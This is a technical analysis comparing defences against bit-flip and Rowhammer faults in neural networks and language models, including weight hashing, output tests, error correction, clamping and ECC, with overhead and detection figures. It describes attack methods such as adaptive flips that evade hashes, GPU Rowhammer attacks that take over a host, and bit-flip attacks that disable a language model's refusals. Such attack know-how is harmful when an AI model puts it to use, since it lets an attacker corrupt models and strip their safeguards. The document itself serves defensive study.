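The detection figures for RADAR count bit flips rather than attacked models. HASHTAG detects an attack if at least one of the layers it hashes has changed, but it catches every flip only if it hashes every changed layer. Catching every flip required hashing seven layers on ResNet18 and eight on ResNet20.

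RADAR would probably also detect close to 100% of attacked models, because an attack escapes detection only if all its flips do. Li and colleagues simulated a million attacks, each making ten random flips in the top bits of a layer of 512 weights. About one attack in 100,000 escaped detection with groups of 32 weights, and about one in a million with groups of 16.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but this figure compares percentages of inference time measured on different machines. HASHTAG ran on an embedded ARM processor that took 20.9 seconds to classify one image with ResNet18, while RADAR ran on a simulated eight-core processor that took 3.3 seconds. The comparison favours HASHTAG because the same checking time is a smaller percentage of a slower inference.

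In absolute terms, RADAR added 60 milliseconds on ResNet18 and HASHTAG added about 2. On ResNet20, RADAR added 3.5 milliseconds and HASHTAG about 0.2. HASHTAG's advantage therefore shrinks to roughly 30-fold on ResNet18 and 18-fold on ResNet20. Part of that remaining advantage comes from HASHTAG reading fewer layers, and the two methods still ran on different processors.

RADAR has low overhead for a check that covers every layer. On ResNet-18, Li and colleagues also timed a 13-bit cyclic redundancy check, which added 317 milliseconds and needed 36.4 kilobytes of storage. RADAR's time overhead would fall if the processor handled images in batches, because it could load and check each weight once per batch.

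### What the check costs on a small device

Storage is small, at 257 bytes per hashed layer. The running time is harder to judge because the share depends on how fast the network runs. Javaheripi and Koushanfar timed HASHTAG on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded systems, and also timed each network on the board's CPU and GPU. Dividing the hash times by the inference times gives:

| Network | Time for hashing | Share of CPU inference | Share of GPU inference |
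|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.1 ms | 0.007% | 0.09% |
| ResNet20 | 0.1 ms | 0.015% | 0.17% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 ms | 0.016% | 0.54% |
| ResNet18 | 0.7 ms | 0.003% | 0.35% |
| ResNet34 | 1.8 ms | 0.004% | 0.78% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.1 ms | 0.004% | 0.05% |

The shares below 0.01% therefore apply only to slow CPU inference. Hashing time is up to 0.78% of GPU inference time, which still fits the team's headline claim of less than 1%. But the GPU was also slow, taking 198.5 milliseconds per image with ResNet18. If better software cut this to 20 milliseconds, the same 0.7 milliseconds of hashing would be 3.5% of inference time.

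Hashing every layer would take much longer. Each step of the Pearson hash depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps must run in sequence. Each step might take five processor cycles, or 2.5 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. At that speed, 0.7 milliseconds is enough to hash about 280,000 of ResNet18's 11.7 million weights. Hashing all of them would take about 29 milliseconds, or 15% of the GPU inference time.

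The CPU could hash the weights while the GPU runs the network, though both would compete for the same memory. The FPGA circuit that Javaheripi and colleagues designed for AccHashtag in 2022 also hashes during inference, and it can avoid most of the delay if it keeps pace with the network. But AccHashtag checks only the layers that its sensitivity analysis selects, so faster hashing alone would not protect the other layers.

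### An attacker who avoids the hashed layers

In HASHTAG's threat model, the attacker knows which layers have a hash, so an attacker could search for damaging bit flips only in the unhashed layers. The attack used in the tests did not do this.

The MobileNetV2 results suggest that an attack could work by avoiding the hashed layers. With three layers hashed, about two of the 50 attacks went undetected, almost certainly because none of their flips landed in those layers. These attacks reduced the network's accuracy to chance without trying to avoid the hashes. A deliberate attempt would probably succeed more often, though it might need more flips. If so, the hashes would make the attack harder but not prevent it.

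Li and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to RADAR. This attacker flipped the ten most damaging bits in ResNet-20, then ten more to cancel the changes in the checksums. When each group consisted of neighbouring weights, RADAR detected far fewer flips. When RADAR grouped weights from distant parts of a layer, detection returned to about the level for ordinary attacks. The attacker did not know the grouping, so the test shows that keeping it secret helps, but not how well RADAR would detect these attacks if the grouping leaked.

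A HASHTAG user could respond by hashing every layer, or by checking different layers each time. Checking five of MobileNetV2's 53 layers per inference would cover the whole network in 11 inferences, or about two seconds on the Jetson's GPU. The check would take an average of about 0.8 milliseconds per inference, by the estimate above. The tampered weights stay in memory, so the check would almost certainly find them within one rotation, but the network might give several wrong answers first.

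### Biases, activations and program code

HASHTAG uses gradients to choose which weight layers to hash, so it can miss the biases and normalization weights that the CoarseHammer attack damages. These parameters take up so little memory that hashing all of them would take little computation. A convolutional layer with 36,864 weights and 64 output channels has only 256 bytes of biases. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights held more than 99.96% of the parameter bits. An 8-gigabyte model with the same proportions would have about 3 megabytes of other parameters to hash. A program could check these parameters in every layer even if it hashed the weights of only a few layers.

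Activations change with every input, so no signature computed before deployment can cover them. Ranger, not the hash, addresses transient faults in arithmetic.

A language model's KV cache is an intermediate case, since a flip there can persist. Some servers share cached data between requests that begin with the same text, so one flip can affect several users. A program can protect this data by computing a check value when storing it and verifying that value when reading the data back.

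*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that an integrity check of these blocks had almost no effect on speed. With Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the server generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. The difference is measurement noise. But the server handled one request at a time and took about 73 milliseconds per token, which is slow enough to hide a small delay. The check might measurably slow a faster server that handles many requests at once. It raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests.

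Attacks can also target program code. Abumandour and colleagues describe FrameFlip, a 2024 attack that flips a bit in the library used for the network's matrix calculations. The weights stay correct, but the program processes them wrongly. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's design or weights, and several programs on the same machine may share the damaged library.

BitShield defends networks compiled into standalone programs. Abumandour and colleagues point out that this excludes the many networks that run in general frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. An operator could also hash the library code, which should not change during normal use, but an attacker could still target the code that performs the check.

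### The timing of the check

If a program hashes a layer before using it, an attacker can flip a bit in a weight between the two steps. The network then uses the bad weight, and the program doesn't detect the change until the next check. Hashing the layer after use is safer, because any persistent flip that affected the answer is still in memory and the program can withhold the answer. An attacker would have to restore the original bit before the check to avoid detection.

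RADAR narrows the gap further by checking weights after they reach the processor's cache and before the network uses them, so it checks the same data that the network processes. It therefore also catches some errors introduced during the transfer from memory. A check that reads the weights separately could miss these errors because its own copy might arrive intact.

### Legitimate changes to the weights

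A hash mismatch can result from either an attack or a legitimate update. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can change many of its weights. When Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six convolutional networks for 50 passes through the data, up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed. After each update, the operator has to compute a new hash from a trusted copy of the updated weights.

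*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses a related problem, tampering with a model before it reaches the GPU. The developer signs a cryptographic hash of the model, and the user's GPU recomputes the hash as it loads the weights. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which helps an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

Lattice hashing, one of Sentry's hash methods, reduces the computation needed to update a model's hash. It hashes each block of data separately, along with the block's position, and adds up the results. When one block changes, the program subtracts the old block's hash and adds the new one, so a model with 1,000 blocks needs two block hashes instead of 1,000. However, Sentry's protection ends once the weights are on the GPU, so an operator would still need another check for bit flips during use.

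### Can hashing keep up with a language model?

Hashing adds relatively little computation to a convolutional network because the network uses each weight many times. ResNet18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image with 11.7 million weights, an average of about 150 per weight. A language model that serves one user typically uses each weight once per token, so hashing would require one step for every multiplication, and often two for 16-bit weights.

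Memory is an even tighter limit. Suppose a model has 8 gigabytes of weights and the GPU can read 2 terabytes per second. Reading all the weights takes 4 milliseconds, which is also the shortest possible time per token if the model needs every weight. A separate pass to hash the weights would have to read them again:

| When the extra pass runs | Added reading time | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| With every token | 4 ms for every 4 ms | 100% |
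| Once per 200-token answer | 4 ms for every 800 ms | 0.5% |
| Once a minute | 4 ms for every 60 s | 0.007% |

Hashing the weights while they are already on the chip avoids the extra reading, but the hash then has to process 2 trillion bytes per second. A single Pearson hash would be too slow, because at 2.5 nanoseconds per byte it would need 20 seconds for the whole model. Dividing the weights into 64-kilobyte blocks would let a GPU hash the roughly 122,000 blocks independently. The hashes would take up only 122 kilobytes, but whether a GPU could compute them fast enough would need testing.

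Cryptographic hashes take more computation per byte. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Sentry's GPU version ran up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. If the full speedup applied to GPT2-XL, hashing it would take about 0.1 seconds, which is acceptable when loading a model but far too slow to repeat for every token.

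### Testing the output instead of hashing the weights

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) check a language model without hashing its weights. Before deployment, the developer runs a fixed test text through the clean model and stores reference data for the last layer's output. After the model generates an answer, but before the user sees it, a program runs the test text again. If the output differs at all from the reference, the program treats the model as faulty.

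The team flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They measured the running time for answers of up to 200 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Length of the test text | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

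The 0.5% for a single test token matches the example above, since the token adds one pass through the weights to about 200. A longer test text needs more arithmetic but gives a small error more chances to reach the output without being rounded away. Across the ten models, a 200-token test detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. The undetected flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

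Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to disable a model's refusal of harmful requests. LM-Fix detected all of them on Llama 3.2 3B, but the attacks were not adapted to evade its test. An attacker who knew the test text could look for flips that don't change the test's result. For example, a language model looks up a stored vector for each token in its input. Changing the vector for a token not in the test text would not alter the result, unless the model also uses that vector to compute its output.

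This method covers some faults that a weight hash misses. If a GPU has a lasting defect in its arithmetic units, the test may trigger it and produce a wrong output. The test will usually miss a single transient fault that occurs during the user's answer, because the fault will be gone before the test begins. The exact comparison may also cause false alarms if a software update changes how the GPU rounds its results.

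Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that an operator could run the test every few minutes instead of after every answer, because Rowhammer attacks are slow. They cite the *GPUHammer* experiments, where producing a useful bit flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. But an attacker can find vulnerable memory cells in advance, so that figure is not a safe guide to how often to check. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked a desktop computer, they searched its memory once and reused the same locations every time the victim loaded its model.

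### Checking weights as they arrive

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses dedicated hardware to check weights as they enter an AI chip. The check uses a secret key and Ascon, a family of cryptographic algorithms for small devices, so it protects against forgery much better than an 8-bit hash.

SILK hides most of the check data in the weights themselves. For a model with 4-bit weights, it works as follows:

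1. Before deployment, the developer divides the weights into units of 512, which take up 256 bytes each.
2. The software adjusts the lowest bits of some weights until each unit satisfies a secret 36-bit condition. It then adjusts later weights to compensate for the error.
3. After every 32 units, the software adds a 128-bit authentication tag. The tags increase the amount of data by 0.2%.
4. During inference, the circuit checks each unit as it arrives. In the fastest setting, the chip starts computing with a unit once the next one has also passed.
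5. The chip keeps its results back until the tag for all 32 units has passed.

The chip computes with the same data it has just checked, so an attacker cannot change a weight in memory between the check and the computation. SILK uses similar checks for activations and for cached keys and values. To update the weights, however, the developer has to repeat the embedding, which takes about twice as long as quantizing the model with the underlying method alone.

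In a simulated design for a small chip, the checks increased the time to read Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a similar design that stores its tags separately. The checking circuit and its memory would take up a quarter of the accelerator's area. Adjusting the weights raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average in each of the 4-bit models tested.

The result would be harder to achieve at the speed of a large GPU. At 600 MHz and 4 bytes per cycle, the simulated chip reads 2.4 gigabytes per second. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second would need about 830 copies of the circuit, which would occupy roughly 40 square millimetres. That is about 5% of the area of an A100 chip, if the design can simply be copied and the manufacturing processes are comparable.

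Qi and colleagues also tested attackers who learn from failed attempts. An attacker who exploited the way the software chooses bits to adjust could make a forgery up to 512 times as likely to pass a single unit's check (a nine-bit advantage). The chip therefore waits for the next unit as well. Successful attacks on that stronger check would be too rare to observe, so the team shortened the checks to between four and eight bits and found that the success rates agreed with the theoretical limit.

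### After the alarm

If HASHTAG finds a mismatch in one layer but some other layers have no hash, the safe response is to replace the whole model, because the unhashed layers could also contain bit flips. Hashing every layer would improve detection and also make repairs faster, since only the layers with mismatches would need reloading.

How well RADAR's zeroing repaired the damage depended on the group size in ResNet-20 too. Ten bit flips reduced the network's accuracy from 90.15% to 18.01%. Zeroing restored it to 81.07% with groups of eight weights, but only to 61.32% with groups of 32.

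LM-Fix can restore the exact weights. The developer treats the weights' bit patterns as whole numbers, runs extra calculations on each layer, and stores the results. After an alarm, the program compares new results with the stored ones to find the rows and columns that contain errors, then solves a set of linear equations for the original values. LM-Fix can repair up to 50 weights per layer, and the stored data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The stored data needs protection, because a bit flip in it could lead to a wrong repair.

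*SANAI* instead places error-correcting data inside the weights and uses a secret key to control recovery. The key makes unauthorized recovery harder, but the paper explicitly does not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

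## How do the two defences compare with other protections, and can they be combined?

None of the five defences in the table below covers every kind of fault. Clamping corrects most transient faults in arithmetic but protects stored parameters poorly. Weight hashing detects changes to stored parameters but not faults in arithmetic. A designer can therefore use both, though the combination still misses some faults.

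In the table, duplication means running each inference twice from the same stored weights and comparing the answers. Checksummed arithmetic adds a quick test to each matrix multiplication. Entries marked E are based on experiments, and entries marked R follow from how the defence works.

| Fault | Clamping | Weight hashing | ECC | Duplication | Checksummed arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient arithmetic fault | Mostly corrected (E) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Detected (R) | Partly covered (E) |
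| Random memory fault in a weight | Partly covered (E) | Detected (R) | Corrected if only one bit flips (R) | Missed (R) | Partly covered (R) |
| Targeted weight flip | Partly covered (E) | Detected (E) | Partly covered (E) | Missed (R) | Partly covered (R) |
| Bias or normalization flip | Missed (E) | Missed unless hashed (R) | Partly covered (E) | Missed (E) | Missed (R) |
| Code flip | Missed (R) | Missed unless hashed (R) | Partly covered (R) | Missed (R) | Partly covered (R) |

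The hashing entries for weights apply only if the program hashes the layer where the fault occurs. Clamping partly protected against targeted flips in tests on floating-point networks and failed against bias flips in tests on integer networks. The ECC experiments hammered GPU memory in general, not the weights of a particular model.

### Repeating all or part of the computation

Triple redundancy, the vote among three copies of the hardware, corrects any single arithmetic fault, but if all three copies read their weights from the same memory, a corrupted weight misleads them all. In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared Ranger with this method and several cheaper ones:

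| Method | Harmful faults covered | Overhead | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | 100% | 200% | Design of the method |
| Selective duplication | about 60% | 30% | Earlier study |
| Unusual-value detector | 99.5% | 74.48% | Overhead measured on Chen and colleagues' own version |
| Learned error corrector | 66.95% | 0.95% | Earlier study |
| Checksummed convolutions | 29.98% | below 8% | Coverage estimated by Chen and colleagues |
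| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% | Chen and colleagues' tests |

These rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different networks and faults, and some methods only detect a fault while others correct it. Ranger's 0.53% also measures arithmetic operations rather than running time, which rose by about 2.4%.

Selective duplication repeats only the calculations that fault injection has shown to be the most vulnerable. The unusual-value detector looks for abnormally large activations and reruns the inference when it finds one. Chen and colleagues report that it flags more than 30% of harmless cases. Its 74.48% overhead may be due more to their version of the detector than to the idea, since Geissler and colleagues later used Ranger's limits to detect faults, which takes little more computation than clamping.

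The checksum estimate probably understates what checksums can do. The original study injected faults only into convolutions, so Chen and colleagues scaled its result by the share of faults that would hit convolutions in the whole network. Their fault-injection method counts output values, so a convolution output that takes 576 multiplications counts the same as a ReLU output that takes one comparison. A real arithmetic fault is much more likely to strike during the multiplications.

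### How a checksum tests a matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3. The first input has weights 1 and 4 to the two outputs, and the second has weights 5 and 2. The outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, which add up to 31.

The program can also get the same total by adding up the weights of each input, which gives 5 and 7, and multiplying these sums by the inputs, which gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If a fault turns the output 14 into 78, the outputs add up to 95 and the totals no longer match. One total is not enough to identify the wrong output, but a second total that uses a different multiplier for each output makes it possible to locate and correct a single error.

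The check takes little arithmetic in a language model. For one token, a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about 33.6 million multiplications and additions. With the weight sums already stored, the check adds about 12,000, or 0.04%. This figure is calculated from operation counts rather than measured as a slowdown, and the delay will be larger if the GPU has to fetch the outputs from memory again. Floating-point rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the program has to allow a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that.

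The check covers memory faults only if the weight sums come from a trusted copy of the weights. If an attacker changes the weight 5 to 69, the outputs add up to 223. A program that computes the sums from the weights in memory also gets 223 and accepts the result. If the developer computed the sums from a trusted copy, the expected total is still 31 and the check detects the change. However, an attacker can raise one of an input's weights and lower another by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged, so these checksums do not replace a hash that uses a secret.

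They also miss corrupted biases, which the program adds after the multiplication, and corrupted normalization weights, which change the inputs before it.

### A smaller model as a checker

DeepDyve, a 2020 design, checks the main model's output against that of a small model trained to imitate it, instead of running the main model twice on every input. If the two models disagree, the main model processes the input again, which corrects a transient fault.

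Abumandour and colleagues tested a checker half the size of the main model. Without any faults, the checker wrongly flagged 9% of inputs. If computing time is proportional to model size, running the checker and rerunning the wrongly flagged inputs adds about 59% to computing time, compared with 100% for full duplication.

The team then flipped 20 bits in the high-precision parameters of each model, although DeepDyve assumes the checker stays intact. The system flagged more than 96% of inputs but could not recover the correct answers, because the repeat computation used the same corrupted parameters.

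A designer could still use those flags to detect persistent faults. If the checker wrongly flags 9% of inputs at random, ten flags in a row would occur by chance about three times in 100 billion, so the system could treat such a run as a sign of a persistent fault and reload both models. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so a system in a car would need a longer run to rule out a false alarm.

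### ECC after the attacks on graphics cards

On NVIDIA's workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC appears to add one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. It corrects any single bit flip in those 16 bytes and detects any two. With three or more flips, the hardware may change the wrong bit and return the data as valid.

*GPUBreach* (2026) reports that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of memory, and that two cloud providers rented out GPUs with ECC off by default. A single bit flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to the GPUHammer project page. ECC would have corrected that flip, and NVIDIA urged its customers to switch it on in July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

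A stronger attack has since weakened the case for that advice. Memory chips counter Rowhammer by refreshing the neighbours of heavily used rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to divert these refreshes. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as heavily as the rows that do the damage. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the damaging rows and accessed them 6.6 times as intensively. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

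The team's figures imply roughly 190,000 flips in the memory they tested across four card models. In 387 cases two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two cases three did. ECC would thus have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but the remaining few are enough for an attack.

When ECC detects an error it cannot repair, the GPU stops all running programs and needs a reset. On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one such stop per hour. For the more vulnerable A5000, they estimate one every 20 minutes. Recovery on a cloud system can take 20 minutes, so an attacker might keep an A5000 out of service about half the time. A card counts as defective after nine of these errors in one memory bank.

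The attack can also succeed without stopping the card first. Triple flips sometimes escape detection, and after a detected double flip, programs can use the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU shuts them down. The team used these two weaknesses to alter the tables that control access to GPU memory and gain full control of the host computer while ECC was on. NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers' exploit code is due for release on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

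ECC is still worth having because it corrects most random memory faults and stops the earlier GPU attacks. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and in Lin and colleagues' tests there were nearly 500 flips for every uncorrectable pair. A sudden rise in that count could warn an operator before the first serious error, unless the attacker already knows which cells to target.

Operators can also keep attackers away from the memory. GPUThor requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU, so a GPU that runs only trusted software is much less exposed. For ordinary computer memory, Abumandour and colleagues list software that physically separates different programs' data. One such system, Citadel, uses 7.2% more memory on average. These measures prevent deliberate bit flips but not those caused by a failing chip or a particle strike.

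### SANAI and Rotated Robustness

*SANAI* corrects altered weights using check bits stored in the model. The developer flips bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where errors do the most damage. Software then computes check bits for the top few bits of each weight in those layers and writes them into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect. The model does not grow, but the less sensitive layers can hold check bits for only about 48% of its weights.

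An attacker could defeat this by flipping many bits in weights that share check bits. SANAI therefore uses a secret key to assign neighbouring weights to different groups. In one test, the gradient-guided attack flipped 500 bits of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and cut its accuracy to 10.1%. The code could repair up to four errors per group. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups had more than four errors and accuracy did not recover. With the keyed groups, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

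On ImageNet, the same setting repaired every group in ResNet-18, but accuracy stayed at 1.5%. It protected only 10% of the weights, and the attack had also damaged the others.

SANAI's results for random errors depend on where the errors fall. With 12% of bits flipped in the protected layers only, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.1%. When the layers holding the check bits had errors at the same rate, accuracy was 89.3%. The hardware version enlarges a small accelerator by 0.41%, but it only detects errors, and software has to repair them.

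Rotated Robustness, the defence by Liu and Chen, leaves the wrong weight in place and limits the damage it can do. If X holds a layer's activations and W its weights, the layer computes XW. A rotation matrix Q multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The developer stores the rotated weights QᵀW, and the GPU rotates the activations during inference. In the simplest case, the rotation replaces a pair of numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For example, activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 give a weighted sum of 0.66. After rotation, the activations are about 4.38 and 4.10, the weights are about 0.283 and −0.141, and the sum is still 0.66. But an error of 1 in the first weight now changes the sum by 4.38 instead of 6. The full method mixes many channels, and mixes those with the largest activations most thoroughly,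 so the reduction can be much greater.

In 1,000 trials with random bit flips, Liu and Chen saw no severe failures in the models they tested. An attacker who knew the rotation needed thousands of bit changes to recreate a failure that had originally taken one flip. On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, the method added less than 0.6% to storage. Processing the prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and generating a token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer.

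The method covers only the int8 weights of linear layers. It leaves out normalization weights, which are CoarseHammer's main target in language models. It also leaves out the scale factors that convert stored integers back to ordinary numbers, and an error in one scale factor can distort a whole group of weights.

### Clamping and hashing together

Chen and colleagues named the combination of Ranger with other techniques as future work, and FT-Transformer already pairs range restriction with checksums. A design that pairs clamping with hashing could work as follows:

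1. The operator keeps ECC on, so that most single flips never reach the model.
2. Before deployment, the developer profiles the clamping limits. From a trusted copy, the developer then computes a hash for every block of stored data, including biases, normalization weights, scale factors and the limits themselves.
3. During every inference, the program clamps outlying activations and logs them.
4. At a fixed interval, the program hashes every block. It also does so at once if outlying activations appear in several answers in a row.
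5. If a hash differs, the program stops answering and reloads the damaged blocks from trusted storage.

Together, the two checks also help identify the cause of an error. A single outlier followed by matching hashes suggests a transient fault. Outliers that recur while the hashes match point to a defective processor or damaged program code, which reloading the weights will not fix. A hash mismatch means the stored data has changed.

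Step 2 uses limits from offline profiling because limits set from the first token, as in FT2, could already reflect a corrupted weight. An integer-only network already confines its activations, so the log would contain little useful information and the design would depend on the regular hash.

The 8-gigabyte language model from the previous section generates a 200-token answer in 0.8 seconds. If the GPU can hash 200 gigabytes per second, a rate that a developer would have to measure, one pass over the weights takes 40 milliseconds. In the worst case, an attacker flips a bit just after the program has hashed it, and the program doesn't detect the change until the end of the next pass.

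| Time between hashes | GPU time spent hashing | Longest time unnoticed | Answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.4% | about 10 seconds | about 13 |
| 1 minute | 0.07% | about 1 minute | about 75 |
| 10 minutes | 0.007% | about 10 minutes | about 750 |

If hashing were ten times slower, a pass every minute would still take only 0.7% of the GPU's time. Clamping would slow the model by more, 3.42% on average if it matched FT2's measured slowdown. ECC could slow a workstation card by up to 10%. A server that handles 32 requests at once would put 32 times as many answers at risk, so an operator may prefer the 10-second interval. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the program could hold each answer until the next pass succeeds.

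The time limits assume that no collision occurs. With 8-bit hashes, a collision would permanently hide about one in 256 attacks that change several weights in one block. An authentication code with a 128-bit tag for each 64-kilobyte block would practically remove this risk. The tags would need about 2 megabytes, but computing them might take longer than the assumed 40 milliseconds.

An attacker could also try to restore the original bits before each pass. This is difficult with Rowhammer, because the direction a cell flips depends on the memory chip. Randomly varying the interval between passes would make it even harder.

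The design does not protect against an attacker who gains full control of the computer, as Lin and colleagues did. Such an attacker could switch off the clamps, replace the stored hashes or change the program that compares them. For the hash check to keep working, it and its trusted values would have to be in separate hardware that the host computer cannot alter.
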